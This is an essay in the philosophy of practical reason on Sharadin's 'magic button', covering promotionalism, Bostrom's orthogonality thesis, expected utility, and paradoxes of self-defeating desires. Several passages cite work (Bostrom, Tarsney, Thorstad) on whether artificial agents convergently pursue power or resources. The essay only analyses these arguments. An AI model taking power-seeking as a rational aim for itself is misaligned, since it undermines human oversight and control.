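# Actions That Would Help Almost Any Agent Achieve Its Goals

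## Goals, instrumental reasons and the magic button

The magic button is a thought experiment in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies what agents have reason to do. It comes from Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in October 2024. Sharadin imagines a button whose only effect, each time an agent presses it, is to immediately achieve one of that agent's goals. Sharadin argues that if such a button existed, every agent would have a reason to press it, and to keep pressing it, whatever the agent's goals were.

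An agent here is anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) puts it. Sharadin introduces the imaginary button to block the tempting inference that, because agents could want anything at all, we can say nothing general about their reasons.

### Goals and the reasons they give

Someone who saves money to visit a sister abroad has at least two goals. The visit is a final goal, which the traveller wants for its own sake. The money is an instrumental goal, which the traveller wants only to buy the ticket. Christine Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay from 1983, warns against confusing the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The warning is useful here because a final goal does not have to be good. A person who wants above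 all to count the grains of sand on a beach, for no further purpose, has a final goal too. Sharadin uses "goal" loosely and ignores any differences between goals, desires and ends.

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves one of the agent's goals. Sharadin gives the example of a man who wants to stay dry in the rain and has a sound umbrella with him. The man has an instrumental reason to put it up. If the umbrella were full of holes, he would have no such reason, because putting it up would not keep him dry. He would also have no such reason if the umbrella were sound but he wanted to get wet, because he would not have the goal of staying dry.

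Philosophers call the relation between a helpful action and a goal "promotion". For example, putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is ruined. Promotionalism about instrumental reasons is the view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. According to Sharadin, almost everyone accepts this view, and some philosophers treat it as true by definition. However, philosophers disagree about exactly what an action must do to promote a goal.

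By that definition, an agent has a reason to do anything that promotes one of its goals, even if it damages ten others. But an agent can have a reason without being required to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the case of someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay. Presumably this person ought not to fly. One can still hold that there is some reason to fly, since flying would get them to the job, and that the expense outweighs that reason. Sharadin's claim that every agent has some reason to press the button likewise leaves open whether every agent should press it.

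Theories also differ on whether an agent's reasons depend on the facts or on the agent's beliefs or evidence. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that she believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. If reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, although her intention fits what she believes and wants. Promotionalism, read at face value, ties reasons to the facts, so the holes in the umbrella remove the reason even if its owner has not noticed them. By the same standard, an agent who mistakes the magic button for a doorbell still has a reason to press it.

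### If agents can want anything

Promotionalism makes an agent's instrumental reasons depend on the agent's goals. If all agents had to want roughly the same things, as human beings more or less do, we could still say plenty about everyone's reasons. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the motives of possible artificial minds, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that they don't have to. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, more or less every point would stand for an agent that could exist, including a brilliant one whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi.

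The thesis is easier to accept given Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A mind could use this skill to pursue any end. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as anyone would, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Offered a choice between agony on a future Tuesday and the mildest pain on any other day, he takes the agony. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

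David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire gives the thesis some support. If Hume was right, an agent could keep learning forever without having to adopt any particular goal. Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, since an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced.

Bostrom attaches some caveats to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long if it could alter itself. The thesis also claims only that these agents are logically possible, which is enough for Sharadin's puzzle. It does not imply that they are all equally likely to exist or equally easy to build.

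An agent's instrumental reasons depend on its goals, and its goals could be anything. This creates a puzzle, because it seems that its reasons could then be anything too, and that we can say nothing informative about them without knowing what the agent wants. The umbrella example seems to confirm this. Umbrellas are useful to most people, but we can imagine someone who wants to get wet, and it may seem that we could find a similar exception for any action.

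Sharadin replies that this conclusion would be "too quick", and uses the button to show why. Suppose two people are in the rain, and one's only goal is to be dry while the other's only goal is to be soaked. An umbrella can help only one of them, but the button can help both, because it dries the person who wants to be dry and drenches the person who wants to be drenched. Each has a reason to press it, even though they have no goal in common. Both premises can still be true, since the two people's reasons depend on their goals and those goals can differ as much as one likes. The button stays useful when the goal changes because its effect changes too. The mistake was to assume that an action has the same effect for everybody, so that changing the goal must eventually make a useful action useless.

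Under promotionalism, all agents share an instrumental reason for an action only if each has some goal that the action promotes, but they need not all have the same goal. In *Hypotheticalism*, McPherson describes the same choice when discussing Mark Schroeder, a philosopher who wants to base all reasons for action on desires and still allow for reasons that everyone has. One could look for a desire that every agent necessarily shares, but Schroeder prefers to argue that, given a loose enough standard for promotion, every possible agent has some desire that the action promotes. The button doesn't need such a loose standard, at least at first sight, because it achieves the agent's goal outright.

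### Convergent reasons and their other names

Sharadin borrows the word "convergent" from Bostrom and uses "convergent instrumental reasons" for instrumental reasons that we can expect agents to have almost regardless of their goals. Bostrom himself writes of convergent instrumental values, which are things whose attainment would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes a convergent instrumental goal as something useful for a wide range of final goals.

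"A wide range" and "almost" are weaker than "every", so, as Sharadin points out, one cannot refute Bostrom just by inventing a single strange goal that the supposedly useful thing doesn't serve. The button is the extreme case, since Sharadin claims that it gives every agent a reason, and a single exception would refute that claim.

Sharadin adopts the word "convergent" with some hesitation, because philosophers had already been discussing such reasons under other names, usually "universal" and sometimes "categorical". Sharadin finds the second label especially confusing. In moral philosophy a categorical requirement normally binds people whatever they want, whereas each agent's reason to press the button comes entirely from what that agent wants. In *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, a critical discussion of Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions*, Evers reports that Schroeder speaks of "genuinely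 agent-neutral reasons", meaning reasons that any agent whatsoever has.

### Putting numbers on what an agent wants

Sharadin adds in a footnote that, because of "some technical complications", the claim that every agent has a reason to press the button may not be strictly true, depending on how we formalise it. Sharadin can safely set this aside because the article uses the button only as an illustration. But anyone who wants to know whether an action really could help every agent has to ask whether the claim still holds once "goal" and "promotes" are defined exactly.

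Decision theory offers one exact way to describe what an agent wants. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. Since agents seldom know for certain how their actions will turn out, the theory also needs a way to score an action with several possible outcomes. This score is the action's expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

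EU(A) = the sum, over every outcome o, of P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, P(o given A) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also uses an umbrella to explain this. A woman is about to go for a long walk. She would hate to get wet, but carrying an umbrella is a nuisance, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Her utilities are as follows.

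| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry but encumbered: 5 | Dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | Wet: 0 | Dry and unencumbered: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If her ranking of the outcomes stays the same but the numbers change to 2 for wet, 4 for dry but encumbered and 8 for dry and unencumbered, the advice reverses. Taking the umbrella scores 4, while leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Since her ranking hasn't changed, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers must mean something.

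The numbers measure the walker's willingness to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure how much someone values a middling outcome. The method is to offer the person a choice between that outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, then find the chance of the best at which they would be equally happy with either. With the first set of numbers, being dry but encumbered lies halfway between the walker's worst outcome and her best, so she would swap it only for a gamble with more than a one-half chance of the best. With the second set, it lies a third of the way up, so she would need more than a one-third chance. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she would take that gamble with the second set of numbers but not with the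 first.

The numbers carry no information beyond this. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice. For the same reason, one agent's numbers can't be compared with another's. If pressing the button raised one agent's utility by 10 and another's by 3, it would not follow that the first agent had gained more.

A utility function also describes wants differently from a list of goals. The walker has two goals, to stay dry and to keep her hands free, so according to promotionalism she has a reason to take the umbrella and a reason to leave it. Her utility function scores whole outcomes, each of which includes both whether she stays dry and whether her hands are free, rather than scoring each goal separately. Sharadin says only that pressing the button achieves one of the agent's goals. To work out the expected utility of pressing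 it, we would also have to know which goal it achieves and what happens to the others.

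## What the button shows about reasons that all agents could share

We can write out the argument for pressing the magic button in three lines.

1. If an action promotes one of an agent's goals, the agent has an instrumental reason to do it.
2. For every agent, pressing the button promotes one of that agent's goals.
3. So every agent has an instrumental reason to press the button.

The last line follows from the first two. The first line states only half of promotionalism, since it leaves open whether an agent could also get an instrumental reason in some other way. Sharadin notes in a footnote that an argument of this form needs only that half.

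### Testing the premises

The idea that an agent has a reason to do whatever helps achieve its goals is harder to accept when the goal is terrible than when it is staying dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and has a button that will start one. Theories that base reasons on desires imply that he ought to press it. If reasons depend instead on what is worth achieving, as value-based theories hold, it is presumably false that he ought to press it.

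Someone who holds a value-based theory can still accept the premise by taking the madman's "instrumental reason" to press to mean only that pressing would serve his goal. The magic button argument then succeeds, but its conclusion is less interesting, because pressing could serve something each agent wants even if, for some agents, there is nothing to be said for pressing.

A decent goal that requires a horrible means is a harder case for the premise. Suppose someone has reason to improve a college's policy, but changes need unanimous approval and one old don resists them all, so the only way to succeed is to kill him. Does this person have even a weak reason to kill the don? According to the encyclopedia, Joseph Raz and Mark Schroeder answer that there may be such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds wrong only because the reasons against are so much stronger. Other philosophers reply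 that it still sounds wrong after everyone has agreed that hopelessly weak reasons count. If they are right, the premise needs an exception for means like this one. The exception probably doesn't affect the button, because pressing it does nothing except achieve a goal, so nobody has to die along the way unless a death is part of the goal.

It is also safer to read "goal" as "final goal". The encyclopedia includes an example from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. A giant loaf would give him his bread but leave no flour for the cake. Kenny wants the bread only for the display, which needs both, so he presumably has no reason to bake the giant loaf. He would have a reason to bake it if merely instrumental goals, such as making bread for the display, could create reasons by themselves.

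Pressing the button promotes a goal of every agent, more or less by stipulation. The button achieves the goal outright, and Sharadin says that "every plausible account of promotion" should count guaranteeing a goal as a way of promoting it. The claim assumes that every agent has a goal. According to Evers, Schroeder doubts that a being with no desires would be an agent. Tarsney makes a similar assumption by giving zero probability to agents who value every outcome equally.

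The case is more awkward when someone was about to get what they wanted anyway. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the patient's pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first and then combine with it into a third drug, which would also relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help bring about the relief, yet the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, however small the drawbacks. Pressing the button to achieve a goal just before it would have come about anyway looks rather like giving the second drug. Whether the press still promotes the goal depends on how one defines promotion.

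### One goal of each agent

Suppose Ana wants to finish her novel and stop smoking, while Ben wants to play the cello and see Peru. Ana presses the button and her novel is complete. Ben presses it and can play the cello. Each of them had a reason to press, although Ana still smokes and Ben has never left home. The argument needs only this:

- For every agent, there is some goal of that agent's that pressing promotes.

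It does not need either of these:

- For every agent, pressing promotes every one of that agent's goals.
- There is some goal that every agent has and that pressing promotes.

Even if every agent has some goal that pressing the button promotes, it doesn't follow that there is one goal every agent has, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't mean that one person is everyone's mother.

A million dollars doesn't promote every goal. Sharadin mentions the goal of buying a stick of gum at the corner store, for which a million dollars is no more use than one dollar. But this doesn't show that anyone lacks a reason to take the million, because a person who wants gum may also want a house. An agent would have no instrumental reason to take it only if all of its goals were like buying the gum. If the orthogonality thesis is true, such an agent is possible, so the million dollars is not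 a magic button. Almost every agent could still have a reason to take it, if agents with only such goals are rare enough.

### Which agents, which goals, which situations

In *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, McPherson goes through the meanings that Schroeder considers for "everyone" in "reasons that everyone has": all possible agents, all possible human agents, or just the agents around here. A reason that all possible humans share might not apply to an intelligent Martian with diabolical tastes. McPherson sees little point in the last option, since anyone willing to restrict the claim that far might as well talk about each agent's reasons separately. The button needs no such restriction, because it would work for the Martian too.

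Evers explains that Schroeder wants moral reasons to survive the loss of any single desire. Schroeder illustrates this with Susan, who wants a cup of coffee and also wants to talk philosophy. There is coffee in the lounge, and philosophers gather where there is coffee, so she could lose either desire and still have a reason to go there. Schroeder hopes that some reasons are supported in this way by virtually any desire an agent could have.

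The button achieves the same security in a different way. A press serves only one goal, but if the agent had lacked that goal, the press would have served another. The reason to press disappears only if the agent has no other goal the button could achieve. Even so, the reason always depends on the agent wanting something in particular. Evers suspects that Kant and many later philosophers had in mind a stronger, moral reason that does not depend on the content of anyone's desires. A button that works by serving desires could not provide such a reason.

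A claim can hold for nearly all goals and still apply only in peculiar situations. Sharadin gives the example of Brett, who must make a meal of either people or poison. Eating people gives him the better chance of getting almost anything he might want, short of his own death, so he has a reason to choose them almost regardless of his goals. Even so, others have little cause to avoid Brett, because he is unlikely to have to choose between those two meals. Similarly, the claim about the button covers every goal, but only for agents who have a magic button within reach.

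Tarsney's definitions help separate goals from situations. To represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, Tarsney gives it a random utility function. The method of drawing the function must not favour any outcome or rule out any pattern of preferences except complete indifference. The agent chooses between two actions that lead to different situations. Suppose we rank situations, for example by how much power they give the agent. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

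The random utility function makes the claim general across goals, and "always" makes it general across situations, but only those where the ranking can compare the options. Tarsney proves that one ranking by power is absolutely convergent, but concedes that a real agent will rarely if ever face two options that this ranking can compare. So even a claim that holds for practically every set of goals may tell us little about the choices that real agents face.

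### Running the argument backwards

So far the argument has assumed only that promoting a goal is enough to give an agent an instrumental reason. Promotionalists usually hold that it is also necessary. Sharadin remarks that it would be very strange for instrumental reasons to have some other source.

If almost every agent has an instrumental reason to perform some type of action, then for almost every agent, performing it promotes at least one of that agent's goals. If no action does this, there are no convergent instrumental reasons. The button is a useful standard of comparison because it achieves the goal outright for every agent. Anyone who proposes a convergent reason, whether to help others or to gather resources, has to identify an action that at least promotes a goal for almost every agent. A critic can then look for a large class of agents with no goal that the action promotes.

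To be informative, a proposal has to describe what agents do without mentioning their goals, as "pressing the button" does. "Doing something that serves one of your goals" promotes a goal of every agent who does it, but that is true by definition, so nobody learns anything from it.

How little it takes to promote a goal also matters. Schroeder suggests at one point that a person who wants to get home on time has a reason to do anything with some chance of getting them there. McPherson objects that almost anything has some chance, including scratching one's ear, running the other way or trying to drive off a cliff. If such a small chance were enough, every agent might have a reason to do everything, which McPherson calls "explosion". There would then be convergent reasons for every action, and running the argument backwards would rule out nothing.

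### Other ways for all agents to share a reason

According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the philosopher David Velleman holds that every exercise of agency aims at self-understanding, and that this drive influences which desires we pursue and how we fit them together. If he is right, all agents have a goal in common. Bostrom's agent that is supposed to care only about calculating the decimals of pi would also have to want to understand itself, so the orthogonality thesis would need some qualification.

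Critics of such views imagine a "shmagent", a being that does much of what agents do but lacks the aim that all agents supposedly must have, and ask why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent. Even if this objection fails, a shared goal does not guarantee a shared reason for any particular action. Keeping a diary might help one person understand herself but only confuse another. To give them both the same reason to act, we would need an action that promotes self-understanding for each of them.

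In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits a related idea from a book Smith published thirty years earlier. The book argued that people have reasons that justify their actions if and only if everyone whose desires and beliefs about means were immune to reasoned criticism would want the same things for their own sake. People's actual desires could differ, as long as their corrected desires would agree. Smith no longer thinks the book's approach can succeed, and starts instead from the nature of agents as beings who can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it. Smith concludes that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements. This conclusion is far more ambitious than the one drawn from the button and requires a more ambitious account of agency.

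Some shared reasons may also be independent of goals. Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* gives the example of Katie, who needs help. Her need seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Someone who holds a value-based theory can accept this without looking for a goal that everyone has or an action that serves everyone's goals. Running the argument backwards doesn't undermine this reason either, because it limits only instrumental reasons.

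The limit would extend to Katie if all reasons for action came from desires. Schroeder describes what other philosophers have concluded from this idea. Gilbert Harman concluded that morality binds only people who have implicitly agreed to it. Philippa Foot, who later changed her mind, concluded that it gives reasons only to people who care about it. John Mackie thought that moral claims had to give everyone reasons, and concluded that they were all false. The button shows that everyone can share a reason that depends on desires, so these conclusions don't follow just from the idea that reasons depend on desires. But it does not show that every agent has a desire that helping Katie would serve.

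### The same press, different effects

Most things are not like the button. In another of Schroeder's examples, Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand being around dancing. There will be dancing at tonight's party, which is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. The party is the same whoever comes, but to work like the button, it would have to change to suit each guest.

We can sometimes find a shared reason by describing the action more generally, as Schroeder does with promises. Al has promised to meet Rose for lunch at the diner, and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital. At noon they have reasons to go to different places, but both reasons come from a shared reason to keep their promises. Al and Andy do different things that both count as keeping a promise, whereas two people who press the magic button do exactly the same thing, down to the movement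 of a finger, and get different results.

Ordinary useful things, such as money, have the same direct effect for everyone and help through what people choose to do afterwards. A simple case based on Tarsney's model shows the difference. One door leads to a room with a cup of tea. Another leads to a room with a cup of tea and a cup of coffee, where the agent may take either. An agent who prefers coffee will choose the room with both. An agent who prefers tea can get it in either room, so we can suppose that it picks a door at random. If we know nothing about the agent's tastes, and ignore the possibility that it likes both drinks equally, the probability that it chooses the room with both is

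1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The extra option makes agents more likely, but not certain, to choose that door, which is how Tarsney's strict convergence differs from absolute convergence. Everyone who opens the door finds the same two cups, and the coffee helps only those who then choose it. If the goal were to get a drink, the magic button would give tea to one agent and coffee to the other, and neither would have to choose again. The button would work even for someone who would have picked the wrong cup, whereas money can't guarantee success because people can spend it badly.

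### From a reason to an action

The magic button example shows only that promotionalism and the orthogonality thesis are compatible with there being a reason that every agent has. It is not evidence that such a button exists, or that any real action resembles one. To find out whether all agents do share a reason, we have to look at the actions they can actually perform.

A reason that every agent has can still be weak. Other reasons can outweigh it, as the cost outweighed the reason to fly to Alaska. Under a common rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, an action is permissible as long as no alternative has stronger reasons behind it, and required if it is the only permissible one. For illustration, the entry gives 25 units of weight to the reason to keep a promise to meet a friend and 100 to the reason to save a child from a burning building. If the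 reason to press the button also had 25 units, an agent that could either press it or save the child would have to save the child. Every agent could face that choice at once, and then none would be permitted to press the button even though all of them had a reason to.

The strength of the reason may also vary from agent to agent. Evers describes a view called proportionalism, on which a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is and how well the action promotes it. Pressing the button promotes the desire very well, because it achieves the goal, but that goal might be a lifelong ambition for one agent and a stick of gum for another. As for real cases, Sharadin thinks that if agents have convergent reasons to acquire extreme amounts of resources, those reasons are probably very weak.

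An agent can also have a strong reason to press the button and not act on it, because it may not know the button is there. Smith distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, the desires and beliefs about means that cause it. An agent who has never heard of the button could have a normative reason to press it but no motivating one. Agents who do know about it may have better things to do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) likewise separates what would help agents achieve their goals from what they are likely to pursue. Sharadin adds that even if agents always have a reason to do something, we shouldn't expect them to do it regularly if they usually have a strong enough reason to do something else.

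## What counts as a goal, and which goals the button cannot serve

People often name their goals by naming things, such as ice cream. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, observes that it is nonsense to talk of promoting ice cream. An action can promote only a state of affairs, such as my having a cone of ice cream. A proposition (a statement that is either true or false) can describe that state. The magic button is supposed to achieve a goal of whoever presses it, so we need to know what the world must be like for a goal to count as achieved.

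Sharadin mentions "technical complications" in a footnote without listing them, and says only that the article returns to some of them when it discusses promotion. Complications also arise from the goals themselves. Some goals have no point at which they are achieved, and at least one cannot be achieved if anyone presses the button.

### Four ways to represent a goal

Sharadin describes an agent, Sia, who wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. The simplest way to represent her goal is as a proposition, "Sia has counted every grain", which is false until she counts the last grain and true from then on. On this view, a goal is achieved when the proposition is true. If Sia presses the button, the proposition becomes true at once.

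We can also represent her goal as a condition that the world can meet to different degrees. A world in which Sia has counted 99% of the grains fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. In Sharadin's 2014 paper, Julie wants six bars of chocolate, so a world where she has five fits her desire better than one where she has four, and no world fits it better than one where she has six. Fully achieving a goal then means reaching the best possible fit. The agent may not know what the best fit is. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may realize only when served instant that not just any coffee will do. The button would have to respond to what this person really wants, even if they would have described it wrongly.

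A utility function over outcomes need not have a best outcome. Suppose Sia wants to count as many grains of sand as possible, on any beach, and her utility for counting n grains is n. If a press of the button gave her a million counted grains, a million and one would still be better. There can be no best outcome even when her utility has a ceiling. If it were n/(n + 1), it would rise through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1 but never reach it. In ordinary life the supply of sand would give her a best attainable outcome, but a magic button could always make more sand.

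We can rescale utilities freely, and no number means "enough", so if we declared Sia's goal achieved once her utility reached, say, 0.99, we would be adding that threshold ourselves. We would be more faithful to her preferences if we changed the button so that pressing it leaves her with more utility than she would otherwise have had. She would have a reason to press this new button too, but it guarantees much less, since a single extra grain would satisfy the guarantee.

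Finally, an agent may care about how things happen as well as how they end up. In the earlier example, pressing the button completed Ana's novel, but if she wanted to write every sentence herself, no press could immediately achieve that. To represent such goals, we need a utility function over whole histories, which assigns a number U(h) to each complete sequence of states h = (s₀, s₁, s₂, ...).

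A goal is achieved at a given moment if the agent gets what it wants in every possible history that continues from events so far, and lost if it gets what it wants in none of them. Someone who wants to see Peru at least once achieves this on arrival, because nothing later can undo it. Someone who wants never to break a promise could lose that goal on any day, but normally achieves it only when there are no more chances to break one. A maximiser like Sia may never achieve her goal, because however well her history has gone so far, it could always go on to include more counting.

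### Goals that are already achieved, or never can be

Anyone who desires to have at least one desire satisfies that desire just by having it. Sharadin thinks we should say that nothing can promote such a desire and that it gives no reason to do anything. If so, an agent with this desire and no others has a goal but no reason to press the button. The argument for pressing therefore has to assume that every agent has a goal it has not yet achieved.

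The same assumption matters for Sharadin's claim that agents would have a reason to press the button repeatedly. An agent with only three goals that stay achieved once achieved has nothing to gain from a fourth press. An agent has a reason to press forever only if it never runs out of unachieved goals.

The button seems able to serve goals of keeping things as they are. *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* defines goals as states that an agent tries to achieve or to keep unchanged. For example, a gardener might want her roses to stay alive until autumn. If "achieved" just means that the roses are alive now, the button has nothing left to do. But if it means that they will be alive until autumn in every possible continuation of events, the button can achieve her goal by making the roses impossible to kill. The second reading seems better, since a gardener who fears frost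 has a reason to press a button that would protect her roses.

Treating a wish to avoid something as an ordinary goal can also produce bad reasons for acting. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in an artificial reasoning system that represents "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt" and counts anything that leads to a goal as worth doing. In the paper's example, pressing something usually leads to not being hurt, so the system derives a goal to press, even though it has no general need to press and should not do so when a light is on. It could derive a goal to whistle in the same way if whistling is usually followed by not being hurt, but a harmless action does not serve a goal merely because the goal remains achieved afterwards.

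Other goals are logically impossible. No button could help someone whose only goal is to find the largest prime number, even if its magic could override the laws of physics. Sharadin gives the example of wanting to have no desires at all. This desire can't be satisfied while it exists, because it is itself a desire, and once it is gone there is nothing left to satisfy. Surgery or therapy could only remove it. Sharadin thinks an agent can still promote this desire, for instance by undergoing Buddhist training that reduces her desires from 511 to 499. So a button that brought people closer to their goals could help her, although the magic button couldn't.

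Sharadin also counts the desire to live forever as certain to go unsatisfied, since however long someone has lived, they still have to survive tomorrow. A pill that adds a thousand years to their life would still promote the desire. But this case seems different from that of the largest prime. If a goal is achieved once every possible continuation of events gives the agent what it wants, pressing the button could achieve this one by making the agent unable to die, even though the agent would never finish living forever.

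Even the desire to have no desires may be one the button can serve. Sharadin assumes that a desire can be satisfied only if the person still has it when its object comes about. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, mentions a theory without this assumption. If I now want chocolate cake on my next birthday, but no longer want it when I get it, this theory counts my present desire as satisfied. On that theory, a press that wiped out all of someone's desires would satisfy their desire to have none.

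### An agent who wants nobody to press the button

Imagine an agent, Nora, whose only goal is that nobody ever presses the magic button. Nobody has pressed it yet, but she could press it now. If she does, her goal can no longer be achieved.

1. Nora presses the button.
2. Whenever an agent presses the button, one of that agent's goals is achieved.
3. Nora's only goal is that nobody ever presses the button.
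4. So nobody ever presses the button, which contradicts line 1.

If Nora is a possible agent who can press the button, no button could achieve a goal of every possible agent who pressed it. In that case, the description of the button contains a contradiction that is easy to miss, like the description of a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. There can be no such barber, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

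The contradiction depends on Nora having no other goals. If she also wanted a cup of tea, a press could bring her the tea and ruin her other goal, and we would then have to ask whether it had helped her overall. We also can't save the definition by pointing out that she will never press the button. That would make line 2 vacuously true, whatever a press would do, and a reason to press has to depend on what would happen if she did.

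Nora's goal easily fits Skow's rough account of desire, though someone defending the claim that the button serves every goal might deny that she is possible. On Skow's account, to have a desire is to be disposed to act in ways that one believes would bring about certain possible worlds, so a desire must divide the possible worlds consistently into those the agent wants and those it doesn't. Nora wants the worlds in which nobody presses the button, and she can act on this by hiding the button or cutting its wires.

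Skow contrasts this sort of case with a stranger desire from Heathwood's *The Problem of Defective Desires*. Suppose someone desires that this very desire not be satisfied. Then it is satisfied if and only if it is not. We can't consistently sort worlds into those this person wants and those they don't, so Skow thinks we can deny that anyone could have such a desire, even if a hypnotist has persuaded someone that they do. We can say the same of an agent whose only goal is that none of its goals be achieved.

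But "achieving nothing" can also describe a consistent goal. A recluse might want never to cause any change in the world. His goal passes Skow's test, since we can easily tell the worlds where he succeeds from those where he doesn't. Yet the button cannot serve him, because pressing it would be a change he caused.

### The paradox of wanting one's life to go badly

Philosophers of welfare have discussed a similar problem. On a simple desire-satisfaction theory, each satisfied desire makes a person's life go better and each frustrated desire makes it go worse, by an amount that depends on the desire's strength. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2006) imagines a man, Epimenides, with just two desires. He has a desire of strength 5 for an apple, which he doesn't get, and a desire of strength 10 for his life to go badly.

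If this second desire is satisfied, his life has a value of 10 − 5 = 5, so it is going well and the desire is not satisfied after all. If the desire is frustrated, his life has a value of −10 − 5 = −15, so it is going badly, as he wanted, and the desire is satisfied. This theory therefore implies that Epimenides' life goes well if and only if it doesn't.

Bradley considers several solutions and argues that none is complete. One is to count only desires worth having, but a man with a strong sense of justice who has done terrible things might want his own life to go badly, and we might think better of him for it. A similar restriction would be even less useful for the button, which was supposed to give agents a reason to press it whatever their goals were.

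Another possible solution is to ignore desires about one's own desires. Bradley replies that this would be arbitrary, because a smoker who wants to be rid of the desire to smoke is better off if she loses it. Similarly, excluding all goals that concern the button would exclude too many. A father who wants to keep the button away from his children has an ordinary goal, and a press could achieve it by putting the button permanently out of their reach.

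Banning only desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Bradley imagines someone who lives for two days and has one desire each day, neither of them about his whole life. On Tuesday he desires that his life not go well on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he desires that it went well on Tuesday. If his Tuesday desire is satisfied, then Tuesday goes well, which satisfies his Wednesday desire, so Wednesday goes well too and his Tuesday desire is not satisfied. If his Tuesday desire is not satisfied, then Wednesday goes well, so his Wednesday desire is satisfied and Tuesday went well after all. Skow adds a case with two people, where A's only desire is that B be well off and B's only desire is that A be badly off. It would be strange to say that these two people could not exist.

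Bradley rejects the common first thought that this is just a version of the liar paradox, in which a sentence says of itself that it is false. The liar sentence is obviously defective, he argues, but wanting one's life to go badly seems unproblematic until we add a particular theory of welfare. Heathwood defends the desire theory by pointing to a paradox that needs no theory of welfare, which arises when a person wants more of their desires to be frustrated than satisfied. On this reply, everyone needs a solution to the paradox, and desire theorists can use the same one.

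We cannot defend the button that way. Nora's goal makes sense by itself and leads to a contradiction only once we add a button that works for everybody, so we have to change the definition of the button.

Another of Skow's examples makes it harder to dismiss the awkward desires as impossible. A man is eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20, and he also wants to be badly off, with strength 10. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. As he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and once its strength drops below 10, the paradox appears. A theorist who calls the paradoxical combination impossible must say that the man stops wanting to be badly off at that moment, although he notices no such change. Denying that Nora is possible raises a similar problem. She might have wanted for years that nobody ever press a magic button, if one were built, and it would be odd if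 just building one made her lose that goal.

### Whether degrees of satisfaction solve the problem

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. A desire of strength 10 that is satisfied to degree r then adds 10r to the value of a life. For Epimenides this gives

w = 10r − 5,

where w is his welfare and r is the degree to which his desire to be badly off is satisfied. We also need a rule for how r depends on w. Suppose, for illustration, that r = −w/10 as long as w is between −10 and 10, so that the desire is better satisfied the worse his life goes. Then w = −w − 5, so w = −2.5 and r = 0.25. His life is going slightly badly, his desire to be badly off is satisfied to a small degree, and the two facts fit together.

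The exact rule doesn't matter much, as long as r changes continuously with w. At w = −15, 10r − 5 is at least w, because r can't be less than −1. At w = 5, it is at most w, because r can't be more than 1. The two must therefore be equal for some w in this range. The original paradox arose because satisfaction was all or nothing, so it could skip the value at which they are equal.

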